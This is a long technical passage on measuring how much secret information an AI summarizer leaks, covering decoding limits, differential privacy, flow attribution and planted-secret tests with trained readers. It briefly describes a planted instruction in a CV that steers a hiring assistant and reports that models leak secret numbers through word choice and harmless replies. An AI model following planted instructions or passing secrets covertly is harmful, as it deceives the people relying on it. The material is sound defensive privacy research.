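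The terms for one summary of one file are only a diagnostic. *Estimating Privacy Leakage of Augmented Contextual Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) removes part of the context and uses the change in the next token's log-probability as a lower-bound estimate of leakage. A small change doesn't guarantee that the text is safe, because a different file might have made the same text much more or less likely.

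To guarantee a limit on leakage, the company can change how the model draws its tokens. At each step, the decoder (the software that chooses the next token) computes both sets of probabilities. If a token's log-ratio exceeds 0.05 bits, the decoder lowers the token's probability until the ratio equals that limit, and gives the excess probability to tokens still below their limits. Over 200 tokens, the log-ratio is at most 200 × 0.05 = 10 bits for every file and every summary. The summary can be ordinary prose, but its min-capacity is no higher than that of the ten-bit form.

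If the reference gives "staff" and "teams" a probability of 0.5 each, this decoder would lower the probability of "staff" from 0.6 to 0.518 when the company plans layoffs. A reader would then have a 51.8% chance of guessing correctly from this word whether layoffs are planned. A limit of 0.05 bits on the average log-ratio would leave the probability at 0.6, because the average is only 0.03 bits.

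The limit most restricts the words that depend most on the file. Suppose the model gives a word a probability of 1 and the reference gives it 1/16, a log-ratio of 4 bits. The decoder would allow that word only 6.5% of the time and would usually write one that is more likely under the reference. If unused budget carries forward, the decoder accumulates 4 bits after 80 tokens on which the two models agree exactly, which is enough to write that one word without restriction.

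He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, built a decoder of this kind to stop models from reproducing copyrighted books. Their reference is a "safe" model trained only on openly licensed text, and the model they restrain was trained on much broader data. At each step, the decoder multiplies powers of the two models' probabilities, choosing the powers that keep the result as close as possible to the unrestrained model within the budget. This version limits the average log-ratio, and a second version limits the largest.

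With Llama 3.1 70B and a safe model of 1.8 billion parameters, 53% of the claims in generated biographies were correct when the decoder removed at least three quarters of the excess copying. With the safe model alone, 9% were correct. Carrying budget forward worked better than setting a fixed limit per token or making the whole budget available at once. The version that limits the largest log-ratio produced more fluent but less accurate text.

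The budgets that He and colleagues tested are too large for a small secret, though. They ranged from 0.1 to 20 per token on texts of 200 tokens, so even the smallest total is 20, more than the 17 bits of the merger secret. The slowdown would also be greater for a summarizer. Their decoder was only 1.1 times slower than the large model alone because the safe model is small. A rival method that runs the large model twice was 2.0 times slower, and that figure is a better guide when the reference is the same model.

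Yuan and colleagues tested tighter budgets in a system where a small model on the user's computer reads a private document and a large cloud model sees only what the user approves. The small model adjusts the cloud model's token probabilities, and a ledger counts each token's divergence from a public reference against the answer's budget. Once an answer has used up its budget, the system draws the remaining tokens from the reference. When the researchers planted a six-digit account code (19.9 bits) in a document, budgets of 5.8 and 23 bits both kept it out of every answer.

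Useful answers required more bits than that on school mathematics problems whose numbers the cloud model could not see. With no limit, the system raised the small model's accuracy from 41% to 83% and counted an average of 75 to 104 bits per answer. With budgets of 23 bits or less, accuracy stayed close to that of the cloud model without the numbers, while 92 bits recovered about two thirds of the gain. These solutions had to use the private numbers at every step. A merger summary based mostly on permitted content should need fewer bits, but testing is the only way to find out how many fewer.

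### Differential privacy and near access-freeness

Local differential privacy requires that no output be more than 2^ε times as likely under one file as under any other. If the analyst uses the model's probabilities for any single file as r, every log-ratio is at most ε, so maximal leakage is also at most ε. Issa and colleagues show that a designer needs local differential privacy when even a very rare revealing output is unacceptable and the reader's prior could be anything.

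Local differential privacy is often too strict for text. "Staff" is 1.5 times as likely with layoffs as without, so ε must be at least 0.58 bits, although the min-capacity is only 0.26 bits. In the four-firm channel, ε is infinite because firm A never produces an "insurer" summary. The decoder with a limit of 0.05 bits per token doesn't satisfy the condition either, since it limits how much the file can raise a word's probability but not how much the file can lower it. The decoder's 10-bit bound still covers whatever the reader learns from a missing word.

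Ordinary differential privacy instead compares the output's probabilities before and after one document in a set changes. *InvisibleInk* (2025), which generates text from a set of sensitive documents, requires those probabilities to stay nearly the same whichever document changes. When a summary draws on a single merger file, no other documents obscure that file's contribution.

A closer relative comes from copyright. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, call a model k-near access-free if, for every protected work, its output probabilities differ by at most k bits from those of a safe model trained without that work. They measure the difference by either the average or the largest log-ratio. With the largest, the chance of any event E satisfies

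P(E) ≤ 2ᵏ × P(E under the safe model).

With the average, they need an extra assumption that the log-ratio seldom strays far from its mean.

The mathematics is the same as for the reference model, except that the protected text is in the training data instead of the file being summarized. Suppose the reference model would name the real target by accident once in 100,000 summaries. With a limit of k = 10 bits, the actual model can name it at most about once in 98. But a k that suits copyright may be far too high for secrets, because, as Vyas and colleagues point out, leaking a few bits is unlikely to infringe a copyright but could be a serious breach of privacy.

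Another method needs no new decoder. The system writes a complete text and computes its log-ratio. If the log-ratio exceeds k, the system discards the text and tries again. If it accepts a share ν of the texts, the largest log-ratio under the resulting output distribution is at most k + log₂(1/ν). For example, accepting half gives a bound of k + 1 bits.

For a summarizer, ν could be very small for some files, which would weaken the bound where the summaries are most revealing. The company can avoid this by making one attempt and, if the log-ratio is above k, releasing a summary from the reference model instead. The probability of any released text is then at most (2ᵏ + 1) × r(y), so the min-capacity is at most log₂(2ᵏ + 1) for every file. With k = 10 this is 10.001 bits. The reader must not be able to tell from a label or a delay which model wrote the summary.

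Near access-freeness depends on what the safe model already has. Vyas and colleagues note that if a user pastes a protected text into the prompt and asks for a copy, the safe model will copy it too, so the definition still holds. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that models can meet the definition and still enable verbatim copying, and notes that the protection for one prompt doesn't extend to many prompts. For summaries, this is another reason to check what remains in the reference's file and to set the prompt in advance.

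### Small changes to the input: GIF

Running a reference model shows the effect of removing restricted content altogether. *GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) instead measures the effect of changing that content very slightly. The goal is a quantitative semantics for information flow in language models, meaning a precise definition of how much information passes from a piece of the input to the output. Earlier systems attached labels such as "confidential" to whole prompts, and the labels soon spread to everything because any input token may affect any output token.

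A language model represents each input token by a list of numbers called an embedding. Geometric information flow (GIF) adds random noise of variance τ to the embeddings of a chosen passage and leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged. The goal is to measure the mutual information between that noise and the next token. Computing it exactly would require averaging the output probabilities over all possible noise, which is the same obstacle as with p(y). Štorek and colleagues avoid this average in the same way, using the output probabilities for the unchanged prompt as r.

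For small noise, the resulting bound depends only on how sensitive the model is near the actual prompt. The measure is

GIF = ½ log det(I + τM), with M = JᵀWᵀFWJ.

J describes how the noise moves the model's internal state, W turns that state into raw scores for the tokens, and F describes how changes in the scores alter the token probabilities. GIF is large if small changes to the passage would noticeably alter what the model writes next. Computing all of M takes too much computation for large models, so the system estimates the sum of its diagonal entries from a few random directions. That sum times τ/2 is slightly larger than GIF when τ is small.

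The central theorem states that GIF is "locally sound":

true information flow ≤ GIF + o(τ).

The term o(τ) stands for an error that shrinks faster than τ as the noise goes to zero. GIF therefore cannot understate the flow by a fixed proportion of τ in that limit. The theorem does not give the size of the error for any particular amount of noise. Štorek and colleagues proved the mathematics in Lean, a program that checks proofs, assuming that the model responds almost linearly to small changes.

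The main example is a hiring assistant that reads a CV containing a planted instruction to recommend the candidate at a salary of $200,000. GIF attributes 82 bits of flow to the instruction, 27 to the employer's own criteria and 16 to the remaining text. In another example, an assistant turns private notes into a public comment that includes a neighbour's name but not the neighbour's address. GIF assigns the address a flow of zero, while a method based on the model's attention weights assigns it 9%.

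Štorek and colleagues tested GIF with six open-weight models on two sets of planted-instruction attacks and one set of browser tasks involving private information. They ranked the input tokens by their flow into each action and scored each run by the share of top-ranked tokens that belonged to the attack or the private information. They measured how often a run with a violation scored higher than a run without one, where 50% is chance. With the top 50 tokens, this happened 91% and 92% of the time for the two sets of attacks. For private information, it happened 75% of the time, compared with 57% for the attention-based method.

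The rankings also reduce the computation needed for review. A judge model given only the one to three most influential passages scored 0.97 to 1.22 times as high as the same model given the full record. On the attack tests, giving it one passage cut the number of tokens by 63% to 73%. A model with 0.6 billion parameters could produce the rankings for runs by a 120-billion-parameter model, changing the main accuracy score by at most 0.7 percentage points.

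These results support using GIF to find the passages that influenced a summary's wording, but not to measure leakage, because the experiments use only the order of the scores. In a comparison with exact calculations, the estimate that took the least compute ranked tokens almost correctly (a rank correlation of 0.957) even though its scores were far off.

The theorem also concerns tiny changes to embeddings, whereas a reader wants to tell real files apart. Suppose a model always writes "staff" when layoffs are planned and "teams" when they are not. The word leaks one bit, but GIF is close to zero because the model gives the chosen word a probability so near 1 that slight noise has almost no effect. With two possible words, F is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 250 times smaller at a probability of 0.999 than at 0.5. The guarantee covers one token at a time and does not bound how much a whole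 summary leaks about a whole file.

### Where the reference-model bound breaks

Many systems discard unlikely tokens before drawing the next one, for example by keeping only the 50 most likely. If the reference model does this, it may give zero probability to a token in the real summary, which makes the log-ratio infinite. The analyst should leave the reference model's probabilities untruncated, which is allowed because r can be any distribution. The summarizer's probabilities must include the truncation and the temperature, because they have to describe the text readers receive.

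Yuan and colleagues avoid zeros by reserving at least a billionth of the reference's probability for all the tokens outside its list. The bound is then finite but can be very large. With their vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, one token that the summarizer is certain to write could add up to 47 bits to the bound if the reference gives it only the minimum. Log-ratios are also large at temperature 0, because every summary has probability 1 given its file. The log-ratio is then log₂(1/r(y)), the full number of bits needed to encode the summary with the reference model.

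Hidden reasoning causes a different difficulty. If the model writes a private draft s before the summary, then

p(y|x) = Σ p(s|x) p(y|x,s),

with the sum running over every draft it might have written. The analyst could sample some drafts and average, but the logarithm of such an average tends to be too low, which makes the leakage look smaller than it is. A safer method is to count the draft as part of the output. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) proves a bound of this kind, in which the released tokens cannot reveal more than the unreleased internal history does. For a summarizer, though, a draft that quotes the merger file could add hundreds of bits to the bound, even if none of the quotations reach the reader.

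The decoder with a limit on every token handles hidden reasoning much better. If the limit holds after every possible draft, it also holds for the average over drafts, so the 10-bit bound still holds without anyone examining the reasoning. The reference model must not receive the draft, since the draft may contain the secret.

When the company measures log-ratios instead of enforcing a limit, the result depends on which files it tests. Suppose one file in 100 describes a lawsuit that the model always quotes, giving a log-ratio of 60 bits. These files add 0.6 bits to the true average, but a random sample of 50 files has a 61% chance of containing none of them. An archive of old deals could contain none if such lawsuits are new. The largest log-ratio in a sample also depends on which files were chosen, so it isn't an upper bound for files outside the sample.

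Finally, the provider might not reveal the probabilities. Yuan and colleagues' method requires the probabilities of the likeliest tokens, the ability to continue from a supplied opening, and stored intermediate results so that continuing takes little computation. Software for open-weight models offers all three, but hosted services offer only some. A short list of likely tokens is also less useful for the reference than for the summarizer. A token missing from the summarizer's list has at most the lowest probability listed, which is enough for an upper bound, but the probability of a token missing from the reference's list could be almost zero.

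An open-weight model can serve as the reference, because the bound holds for any r, though it will usually predict the summaries less well. It cannot replace the summarizer, because the summarizer's own probabilities define the channel. If the provider withholds those probabilities, the analyst can only assume that p(y|x) is at most 1, and the bound returns to the number of bits needed to encode the text.

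## Estimating leakage from samples alone

Many hosted models return only text. An analyst can still run such a summarizer on files with known contents and estimate leakage from the pairs of files and summaries. The number of runs required depends mainly on how many different outputs the model can produce. For free text, samples can usually establish a lower bound on leakage but not an upper bound.

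### Counting outputs

The simplest method is to fill in the channel table by counting. The analyst draws files from the prior, runs the summarizer on each and records how often each secret occurs with each output. These frequencies replace the probabilities in the leakage formulas. To estimate the chance of guessing the secret in one try, Chothia and Kawamoto (2014), in *Statistical Estimation of Min-Entropy Leakage*, take the largest count for each output, add these up and divide by the number of runs.

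Suppose an analyst runs the four-firm summarizer 25 times per firm. If every count matched its expected value, the largest counts would be 20 for "bank", 20 for "insurer" and 25 for "neutral". These total 65 out of 100, giving the correct leakage of 1.38 bits. But real counts vary. Firms A and B are equally likely to produce "bank", yet in most samples one will produce it more often than the other, perhaps 23 times to 17. The formula always takes the larger count, so the estimate would rise to 1.44 bits. Chothia and Kawamoto's estimates also came out slightly too high, and they were still looking for a correction.

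This error can make a harmless word look like a leak. Suppose the model chooses between "staff" and "teams" by tossing a fair coin, and the analyst tests 50 files with layoffs and 50 without. On average, the estimates will be 0.11 bits of min-entropy leakage and 0.007 bits of mutual information, although both true values are zero. With 10,000 runs, the errors fall to about 0.01 and 0.00007 bits. The error in mutual information falls faster because it is inversely proportional to the number of runs, while the error in min-entropy leakage is inversely proportional only to the square root of that number.

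Chothia and Kawamoto added their method to leakiEst, a tool that estimates several leakage measures from trial runs. They report that estimating min-entropy leakage usually takes many more runs than estimating mutual information. Their confidence interval relies on a chi-squared test, which requires at least 80% of the possible pairs of secret and output to have an expected count of 5 or more. With 64 firms as secrets and 1,000 summary templates as outputs, the test needs about 320,000 runs to cover the 64,000 pairs if all pairs are equally likely.

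Counting fails completely for free text because almost every summary occurs only once, so the estimated leakage doesn't depend on what the summaries say. The largest count for each output is 1, and the formula gives the same result as if every summary identified its secret. The estimate would be 6 bits about the merger target even if the model had never read the file. If the analyst instead uses the counts to guess the secrets behind new summaries, the estimate is zero, because none of the new summaries appears in the table.

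### How many runs maximal leakage needs

Issa and colleagues proved limits on the number of runs needed to estimate maximal leakage. Ignoring constants, and using natural logarithms, an analyst needs at least

|Y| / (θ log |Y|)

runs, and

|Y| log |X| / θ

are enough. Here |Y| is the number of possible outputs, |X| is the number of possible secrets, and θ is the probability of the rarest secret. For 1,000 templates and 64 equally likely firms, the two figures are about 9,300 and 266,000 runs. For all 131,072 combinations of target, price and layoffs, they are 19 million and 1.5 billion.

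The rarest secret matters because maximal leakage counts every possible secret equally, however unlikely it is. The proof of the lower limit uses a channel in which all secrets but one produce every output equally often. Suppose 63 firms use all 1,000 templates equally often, and a 64th firm uses an unknown number of them equally often. The leakage is zero if the 64th firm uses all 1,000 and almost 1 bit if it uses just one. The analyst must therefore work out how many templates that firm uses, and only one run in 64 provides evidence about it. If θ could be arbitrarily small, no number of runs would be enough, because a firm missing from the tests might have a template of its own.

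The constants greatly increase the number of runs needed. By Issa and colleagues' formula, guaranteeing an estimate within 0.1 bits with 95% confidence takes about 970 million runs for the 1,000 templates, and about 49,000 for a reply of "yes", "no" or "unclear" to a question about layoffs. Fewer runs might work in practice, but the analyst would lose the guarantee.

Most of these runs are needed to prevent overestimates. Avoiding only underestimates takes a number of runs that grows with log |X| / θ, regardless of how many outputs are possible. For the 64 firms, about 114,000 runs give 95% confidence that the estimate is no more than half a bit too low. This guarantee is helpful for templates but useless for free text, where it still holds, because the estimator returns about 6 bits, the target's whole identity, whenever all the summaries are different.

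Samples alone cannot give an accurate estimate of leakage for free text. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, there are about 10¹⁰⁶⁰ possible summaries of 200 tokens, and an accurate estimate would need more than 10¹⁰⁵⁸ runs. Issa and colleagues recommend designing systems that people can analyse mathematically, instead of relying on complicated rules that they only believe to be secure.

Sorting the summaries into a few groups makes the problem smaller. For example, the analyst could record only whether each summary contains "staff". By the data-processing inequality, the leakage of this yes/no feature is a lower bound on the leakage of the full text. Conditional maximal leakage needs a separate estimate for each version of the permitted content, so 16 possible closing dates multiply the number of runs by 16.

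### Learning to guess the secret

A guesser that can generalize from similar summaries does not need to have seen the exact text before. *F-BLEAU* (Cherubin, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2019) estimates the smallest error rate any guesser could achieve, which is 1 minus the vulnerability after the output. For some learning methods, theorems guarantee that the error rate approaches this minimum as the number of examples grows. One such method is the nearest-neighbour rule, which finds the example output most similar to a new output and guesses that example's secret. A variant takes a vote among several neighbours.

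Cherubin and colleagues compared these rules with counting on simulated systems, most of which add random noise to a secret number:

| System | Counting | Nearest neighbour | Several neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 secrets, 10,000 outputs, little noise | 35,016 | 333 | 458 |
| 100 secrets, 10,000 outputs, more noise | 152,904 | 152,698 | 68,058 |
| Table of random probabilities, 100 × 100 | 10,070 | 10,070 | 10,070 |
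| Neighbouring outputs always have different secrets | 22,908 | 29,863 | 62,325 |

The figures show how many examples each method needed to get close to the true error rate. Nearest neighbours did far better when similar outputs tended to come from the same secret. They had no advantage in the random table, where similar outputs were no more likely to share a secret, and did worse in the last system, which the researchers built to make them perform badly.

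Without assumptions about the system, no estimator is guaranteed to be accurate after a given number of examples. Cherubin and colleagues explain this with the "no free lunch" theorem, by which all learning methods are equally good at handling outputs missing from the examples, when averaged over all possible systems. They recommend trying several estimators and using the one that converges fastest.

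The analyst has to decide what makes two summaries similar. If two summaries give the same timetable, but one says "staff" where the other says "teams", most measures would treat them as close neighbours, even though that choice of word may leak the restricted information. A measure based on subject matter might work well for estimating leakage about the target's industry but badly for leakage about layoffs.

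The same approach works for other aims. For g-leakage, the subject of *Estimating g-Leakage via Machine Learning* (2020), the analyst would score guesses with the gain function instead of counting the correct ones. In either case, the guesser's results on fresh files give a lower bound on the best possible guesser's results, apart from sampling error. A poor result could mean that the summaries leak little or that the guesser is weak, and the trained readers in the next section have the same problem.

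### Neural lower bounds on mutual information

Mutual information measures how different real pairs of file and summary are from shuffled pairs, in which each summary accompanies a file chosen at random. Neural estimators train a network to tell the two apart. The network gives each pair a score f(x,y), and for any scoring function

I(X;Y) ≥ average of f over real pairs − log₂(average of 2^f over shuffled pairs).

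MINE, a method from 2018, trains the network to maximize the right-hand side. The best score is log₂(p(y|x)/p(y)), which makes the two sides equal. In the "staff" example, where the word has probability 0.6 with layoffs and 0.4 without, this score gives the correct leakage of 0.029 bits. Doubling every score lowers the bound to 0.0015 bits, and setting every score to zero lowers it to zero. A badly trained network therefore makes the leakage look smaller than it is.

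NWJ, an older method, uses a similar bound without the logarithm of an average. Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026) note in *MaxIM* that its estimates are unstable, especially when the true mutual information is large. InfoNCE turns the task into a multiple-choice test, where the network picks the file that belongs to a summary from a batch of N files. Jeong and colleagues also note that InfoNCE's estimate can never exceed log N. A batch of 64 files therefore limits it to 6 bits, and reaching the full 17 bits of the merger secret would require a batch of 131,072.

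All three methods aim at a lower bound on leakage, which can help show that a summarizer leaks but not that its summaries are safe. Even the lower bound is not guaranteed, because the inequalities hold only for true averages, and a sample average can be far from the true one. The term with 2^f causes most of this error, because a few rare pairs with very high scores can dominate it.

### How much N samples can certify

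*Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) shows why an analyst using MINE on N samples cannot confidently report more than about log₂ N bits of leakage. Suppose the network gives a score of F to every real pair in the sample and zero to every shuffled pair. The estimate is then F, which could be any number. But an event with probability 1/N has at least a 25% chance of never occurring in N samples, so one shuffled pair in N might also score F without the analyst having seen one. In that case, the bound is at most about log₂ N.

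They then prove a limit for every possible method. Suppose a method takes N pairs and returns a lower bound that is correct with 99% confidence, whatever the true distribution. With probability at least 96%, the bound it returns is no more than

2 ln N + 5 nats,

or about 2 log₂ N + 7.2 bits. (A nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms and equals 1.44 bits.) For 1,000 pairs, the ceiling is 27 bits, and for a million it is 47. Certifying a leak of 320 bits, the lowest of the earlier compression estimates for a whole summary, would take about 10⁴⁷ pairs. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) puts the result another way: the number of samples has to grow exponentially with the mutual information. McAllester and Stratos also found an error in the proof behind MINE's claim to need far fewer.

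The ceiling for 1,000 pairs is above the 17 bits of the merger secret, so it doesn't rule out proving that a summary reveals the whole secret. It also applies only to methods that must work for every distribution. An analyst who creates the test files knows the prior and can prove leakage above it. Suppose the secret in each test file is a random 320-bit string, and a guesser recovers it from every one of 1,000 fresh summaries. The failure rate is then below 0.3% with 95% confidence, and Fano's inequality gives a leakage of at least 319 bits.

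Knowing the prior also allows a simpler bound, which Jeong and colleagues use in a slightly different form:

I(X;Y) ≥ H(X) + average of log₂ q(x|y),

where q(x|y) is the probability that a trained model gives to the true secret after reading the summary. If the target has 6 bits of entropy and the model's average log-probability for the true target is −4.5, the summaries leak at least 1.5 bits. Jeong and colleagues apply the bound to the opposite task, training a summarizer to keep as much useful information as possible. They prefer it to InfoNCE and NWJ because it has no cap at log N and varies less from sample to sample.

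An upper bound needs more assumptions. One approach is to train a model q(y) of the summaries in general and a model q(y|x) of the summaries given the file, then subtract the second model's average bits per summary from the first's. McAllester and Stratos propose this method for large amounts of information but point out that the result is neither an upper nor a lower bound. It is too high if q(y) fits its distribution worse than q(y|x) fits its own, and too low in the opposite case. *L²M* (2025), which measures the information shared by two parts of a text, also uses an estimator called vCLUB. vCLUB gives an upper bound only if the model closely matches the true distribution, which samples of free text can't confirm.

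### Estimates for documents and summaries

*Information Estimation with Discrete Diffusion* (Foresti, Franzese and Michiardi, 2026) tested several estimators on artificial data with known mutual information. When the true value was 50, MINE returned 7.2 on average and NWJ 6.0, although each had 100,000 samples. Both results are close to 6.9, the natural logarithm of the batch size. The paper's own method, INFO-SEDD, returned 47.8. It trains a model to restore masked tokens and compares the model's predictions with and without access to the other text in the pair.

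They also tried the estimators on news articles and summaries written by the language model BART. Nobody knows the true mutual information for these pairs, but it is zero when each article is paired with a random summary instead.

| Estimator | Scrambled pairs | Real pairs |
|---|---|---|
| INFO-SEDD, conditional version | 10.8 bits | 870 bits |
| INFO-SEDD, joint version | 154 bits | 521 bits |
| SMILE, a relative of MINE | 0 bits | 30 bits |
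| MINE | −0.7 bits | −5.7 bits |

Both INFO-SEDD figures for real pairs exceed the researchers' rough estimates of the summaries' total entropy, which are 369 and 437 bits. MINE's figures are negative, which mutual information cannot be. INFO-SEDD may still be useful for ranking summarizers, since the conditional version's scores correlated at 0.74 with human ratings of how faithful the summaries were to their articles. But it is far too inaccurate to measure leakage about the merger secret, because an error of 10.8 bits on scrambled pairs is more than half the size of the secret.

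Leakage is easier to estimate when the secret is small. In another test, the estimators measured how much a DNA sequence reveals about whether it came from a human or a worm, which is at most 1 bit. INFO-SEDD's conditional version returned 0.88 bits, close to a reference value based on a classifier's accuracy, but estimates from the full set of estimators ranged from about zero to 1.02 bits. Before trusting an estimator, an analyst should therefore test it on scrambled pairs, where the answer should be zero, and on planted leaks of known size.

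*An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (He, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) measures how much information a summary retains from its document. The estimator compares the summary's probability given its own document with the summary's average probability across all documents in the test set. This requires token probabilities, which in most of the paper's experiments came from a different model than the one that wrote the summaries. An analyst could likewise use an open-weight model as a stand-in, although this introduces an error of unknown size.

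The average includes the summary's own document, so the estimate can never exceed log N, which is 7.2 bits for 150 documents. The largest Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-3 models reached this cap on medical records, and models with 3 billion parameters reached it on financial filings. This means only that each summary was enough to identify its document among those in the test. A merger summary could reach the cap by giving an accurate timetable, without revealing anything the reader isn't allowed to know.

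*PromptNCE* (2026) tests whether language models can estimate such quantities when asked directly for the probabilities, and suggests evaluating summaries of patient records as one use. However, a model's estimates would depend on its general knowledge, and a particular summarizer may write in ways that no other model would predict.

### A leak in one document in 1,000

Leaks that are rare but complete are the hardest to find by sampling. For example, the earlier model usually writes a stock paragraph but copies out the whole merger secret one time in 1,000. The model's mutual information is only 0.017 bits, while its min-entropy leakage is 7.05 bits.

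An analyst who tests 300 files has a 74% chance of seeing only the stock paragraph. Every estimator in this section would then give zero, with no variation in the results to suggest that anything was missing. The analyst would need about 3,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one leak.

A run of n tests without a leak rules out, with 95% confidence, leak rates above about 3/n. This table shows the highest leakage of this kind that is still possible after a clean series of tests:

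| Clean tests | Highest leak rate | Mutual information | Min-entropy leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 0.17 bits | 10.36 bits |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.017 bits | 7.05 bits |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0017 bits | 3.82 bits |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00017 bits | 1.21 bits |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.000017 bits | 0.18 bits |

If the only possible leak is a full copy of the secret, a few thousand tests without a leak are enough to bound mutual information at about a hundredth of a bit. Bounding min-entropy leakage at the same level would take tens of millions of such tests, because the reader's initial chance of guessing the secret is only 1 in 131,072, and even a very rare copy raises that chance by a large factor.

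These figures assume that each test has the same independent chance of producing a leak. If certain documents trigger the leak, running the model repeatedly on the same documents adds little. Suppose one document in 1,000 always causes a leak. Testing 3,000 different documents once each has a 95% chance of finding such a document. Testing 100 documents 30 times each takes the same number of runs but has only a 9.5% chance.

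The analyst also has to recognise a leak. Searching for the target's name would find a copied paragraph, but not a code planted in the choice of synonyms. If every summary contained such a code, the leakage would be 17 bits, but an estimator that wasn't designed to detect the code might miss it even with thousands of samples. Samples of free text therefore cannot establish a general upper bound on leakage.

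### Which figures samples can support

| Figure | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Any leakage measure for a short form or menu | Few possible outputs, and enough runs for every secret |
| A lower bound on leakage about one fact | A known prior, and a guesser tested on fresh files |
| The rate of recognisable leaks | Test files that resemble the real ones, and a reliable way to detect a leak |
| A comparison between two summarizers | The same files and estimator for both, with scrambled pairs as a check |
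| An upper bound for free text | An extra assumption, such as an accurate model of how the summaries depend on the files |

These figures apply only to the channel the analyst tested, so the analyst has to collect new samples whenever the provider updates the model. A company that needs an upper bound on leakage through free text should obtain the model's probabilities or limit the possible outputs before paying for more runs.

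## Measuring leakage with trained readers

The most direct way to test a summarizer for leakage is to try to recover secrets from its summaries. An analyst puts random secrets into test files, collects the summaries and trains a reader to identify each secret from its summary. The reader can be a fine-tuned language model or a simple classifier that counts words. Its accuracy on summaries it has never seen gives a lower bound on the leakage. Even if this reader fails, a better one might succeed, and samples of free text cannot rule that out.

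Searching the summaries for the secrets is easier but, like the string matching discussed earlier, misses indirect descriptions. *CanaryBench* (2026), which tests summaries of grouped chatbot conversations, plants invented email addresses, phone numbers and phrases and searches for them word for word. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026), which deals with synthetic data, instead trains an attack model that can combine weak signals even when no text repeats a planted phrase.

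### A planted-secret test for the merger file

The company could test for leakage about the merger target like this:

1. Draw a target at random from the 64 firms and write a complete file around it, including the sector, the city and anything else that would differ for that firm. Draw the timetable separately. Repeat until there are 4,000 files.
2. Summarize each file once, with the same model, instructions and temperature as in real use.
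3. Train several readers on 3,200 of the summaries, giving them the permitted list of dates as well as the text. Compare the readers on another 400 summaries.
4. Run the best reader once on the last 400 summaries and count the targets it names correctly.

Because the timetable does not depend on the target, the dates alone cannot help the reader, and any success above chance is leakage beyond the permitted content. In real files, the dates may hint at the target, and the company can measure how much they reveal by training a reader on only the dates from past files.

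The company must not use the last 400 summaries to choose the reader. A reader that guesses at random will name about 6 of the 400 targets, but the luckiest of 20 such readers will typically name 11, which would look like a leak of 0.8 bits. The company should also train a reader on the same summaries with the targets shuffled. If that reader beats chance, the test has a mistake. Fairoze and colleagues ran this check on their trained readers, and none beat chance by more than 0.02.

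### Converting success to bits

Suppose the best reader names 40 of the 400 targets correctly. Without the summary, a guess would be right 1 time in 64, so the summary multiplies the chance of success by 0.10 × 64 = 6.4. The leakage is

log₂(0.10 / (1/64)) = log₂ 6.4 = 2.7 bits.

Apart from sampling error, this is a lower bound on min-entropy leakage and therefore on min-capacity. With 400 cases, the 95% interval for the reader's true success rate is about 7.4% to 13.3%, which corresponds to 2.2 to 3.1 bits of leakage. The company can therefore say with reasonable confidence that the summaries leak at least 2.2 bits. The upper end applies only to this reader, and another could exceed it.

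The same result says much less about mutual information. The inequality that Yuan and colleagues use to limit guessing also gives a minimum here, with s as the reader's success rate and g as the rate expected by chance:

I(X;Y) ≥ s log₂(s/g) + (1 − s) log₂((1 − s)/(1 − g)).

For 40 correct targets, the minimum is only 0.15 bits. Leakage is this low if every summary gives the reader the same weak hint, raising one firm's probability to 10%. If about 9% of the summaries instead named the target outright and the others revealed nothing, the reader would still score 10%, but the mutual information would be 0.51 bits. The table treats each observed score as the reader's true success rate:

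| Secret | Correct out of 400 | Min-entropy leakage, at least | Mutual information, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 12 | 0.94 bits | 0.01 bits |
| Target | 40 | 2.7 bits | 0.15 bits |
| Target | 200 | 5 bits | 2.0 bits |
| Target | 400 | 6 bits | 6 bits |
| Layoffs | 240 | 0.26 bits | 0.03 bits |

A random guesser scores 12 or more less than 3% of the time, so 12 is about the lowest score that the company could distinguish from luck. With 400 test summaries, the company will therefore often miss leaks about the target of much less than one bit. For the layoffs, where a random guesser is right half the time, a score of 240 gives an interval of 0.14 to 0.37 bits.

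### Numbers recovered from harmless replies

Fairoze and colleagues ran a planted-secret test of this kind in their number experiments. For each of the eight models, they drew 1,000 random numbers of each length (one, two, four and eight digits). For each number, they collected ten replies to each of 18 harmless requests, including requests for lists of random numbers, a recipe, a trivia quiz and invented sports statistics. Their main readers were copies of Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model, fine-tuned to name the digits. They scored the readers on a held-out tenth of the secrets.

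The readers named one-digit secrets every time for six of the eight models. The models differed more on four-digit secrets. For Claude Opus 4.6, the readers succeeded 82% of the time, which is 8,200 times the chance rate of 1 in 10,000 and converts to log₂ 8,200 = 13.0 bits out of a possible 13.3. The 44% success rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro still converts to 12.1 bits, because halving the success rate lowers this measure by only one bit. Mutual information separates the two models better, with a minimum of 10.2 bits for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.9 bits for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

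The readers still identified 37% and 99% of the one-digit secrets for GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast, respectively, the two models that resisted the attack on longer numbers. At eight digits, the best reader identified only 41% of the digits for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Leakage was greatest for the first digit, which holds 3.3 bits and which a reader could identify every time for that model.

These results are for the combination of request and reader that revealed the most. Requests for lists of numbers the same length as the secret leaked most. Open-ended requests, such as one for a recipe with exact measurements, leaked nothing detectable about two-digit secrets. On this evidence, a summary with few numbers seems fairly safe.

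A further experiment makes that less certain. Fairoze and colleagues took 178 requests that real users had sent to chatbots, planted a one-digit secret, and deleted every digit from the replies. They then trained separate readers on the replies' length, style, and meaning (represented by an embedding). For Opus, the reader that used meaning identified 61% of the secrets, against 10% by chance, which amounts to a leak of 2.6 of the secret's 3.3 bits. All six models leaked to at least one reader. With only 80 test cases, the percentages are uncertain by about ten points either way.

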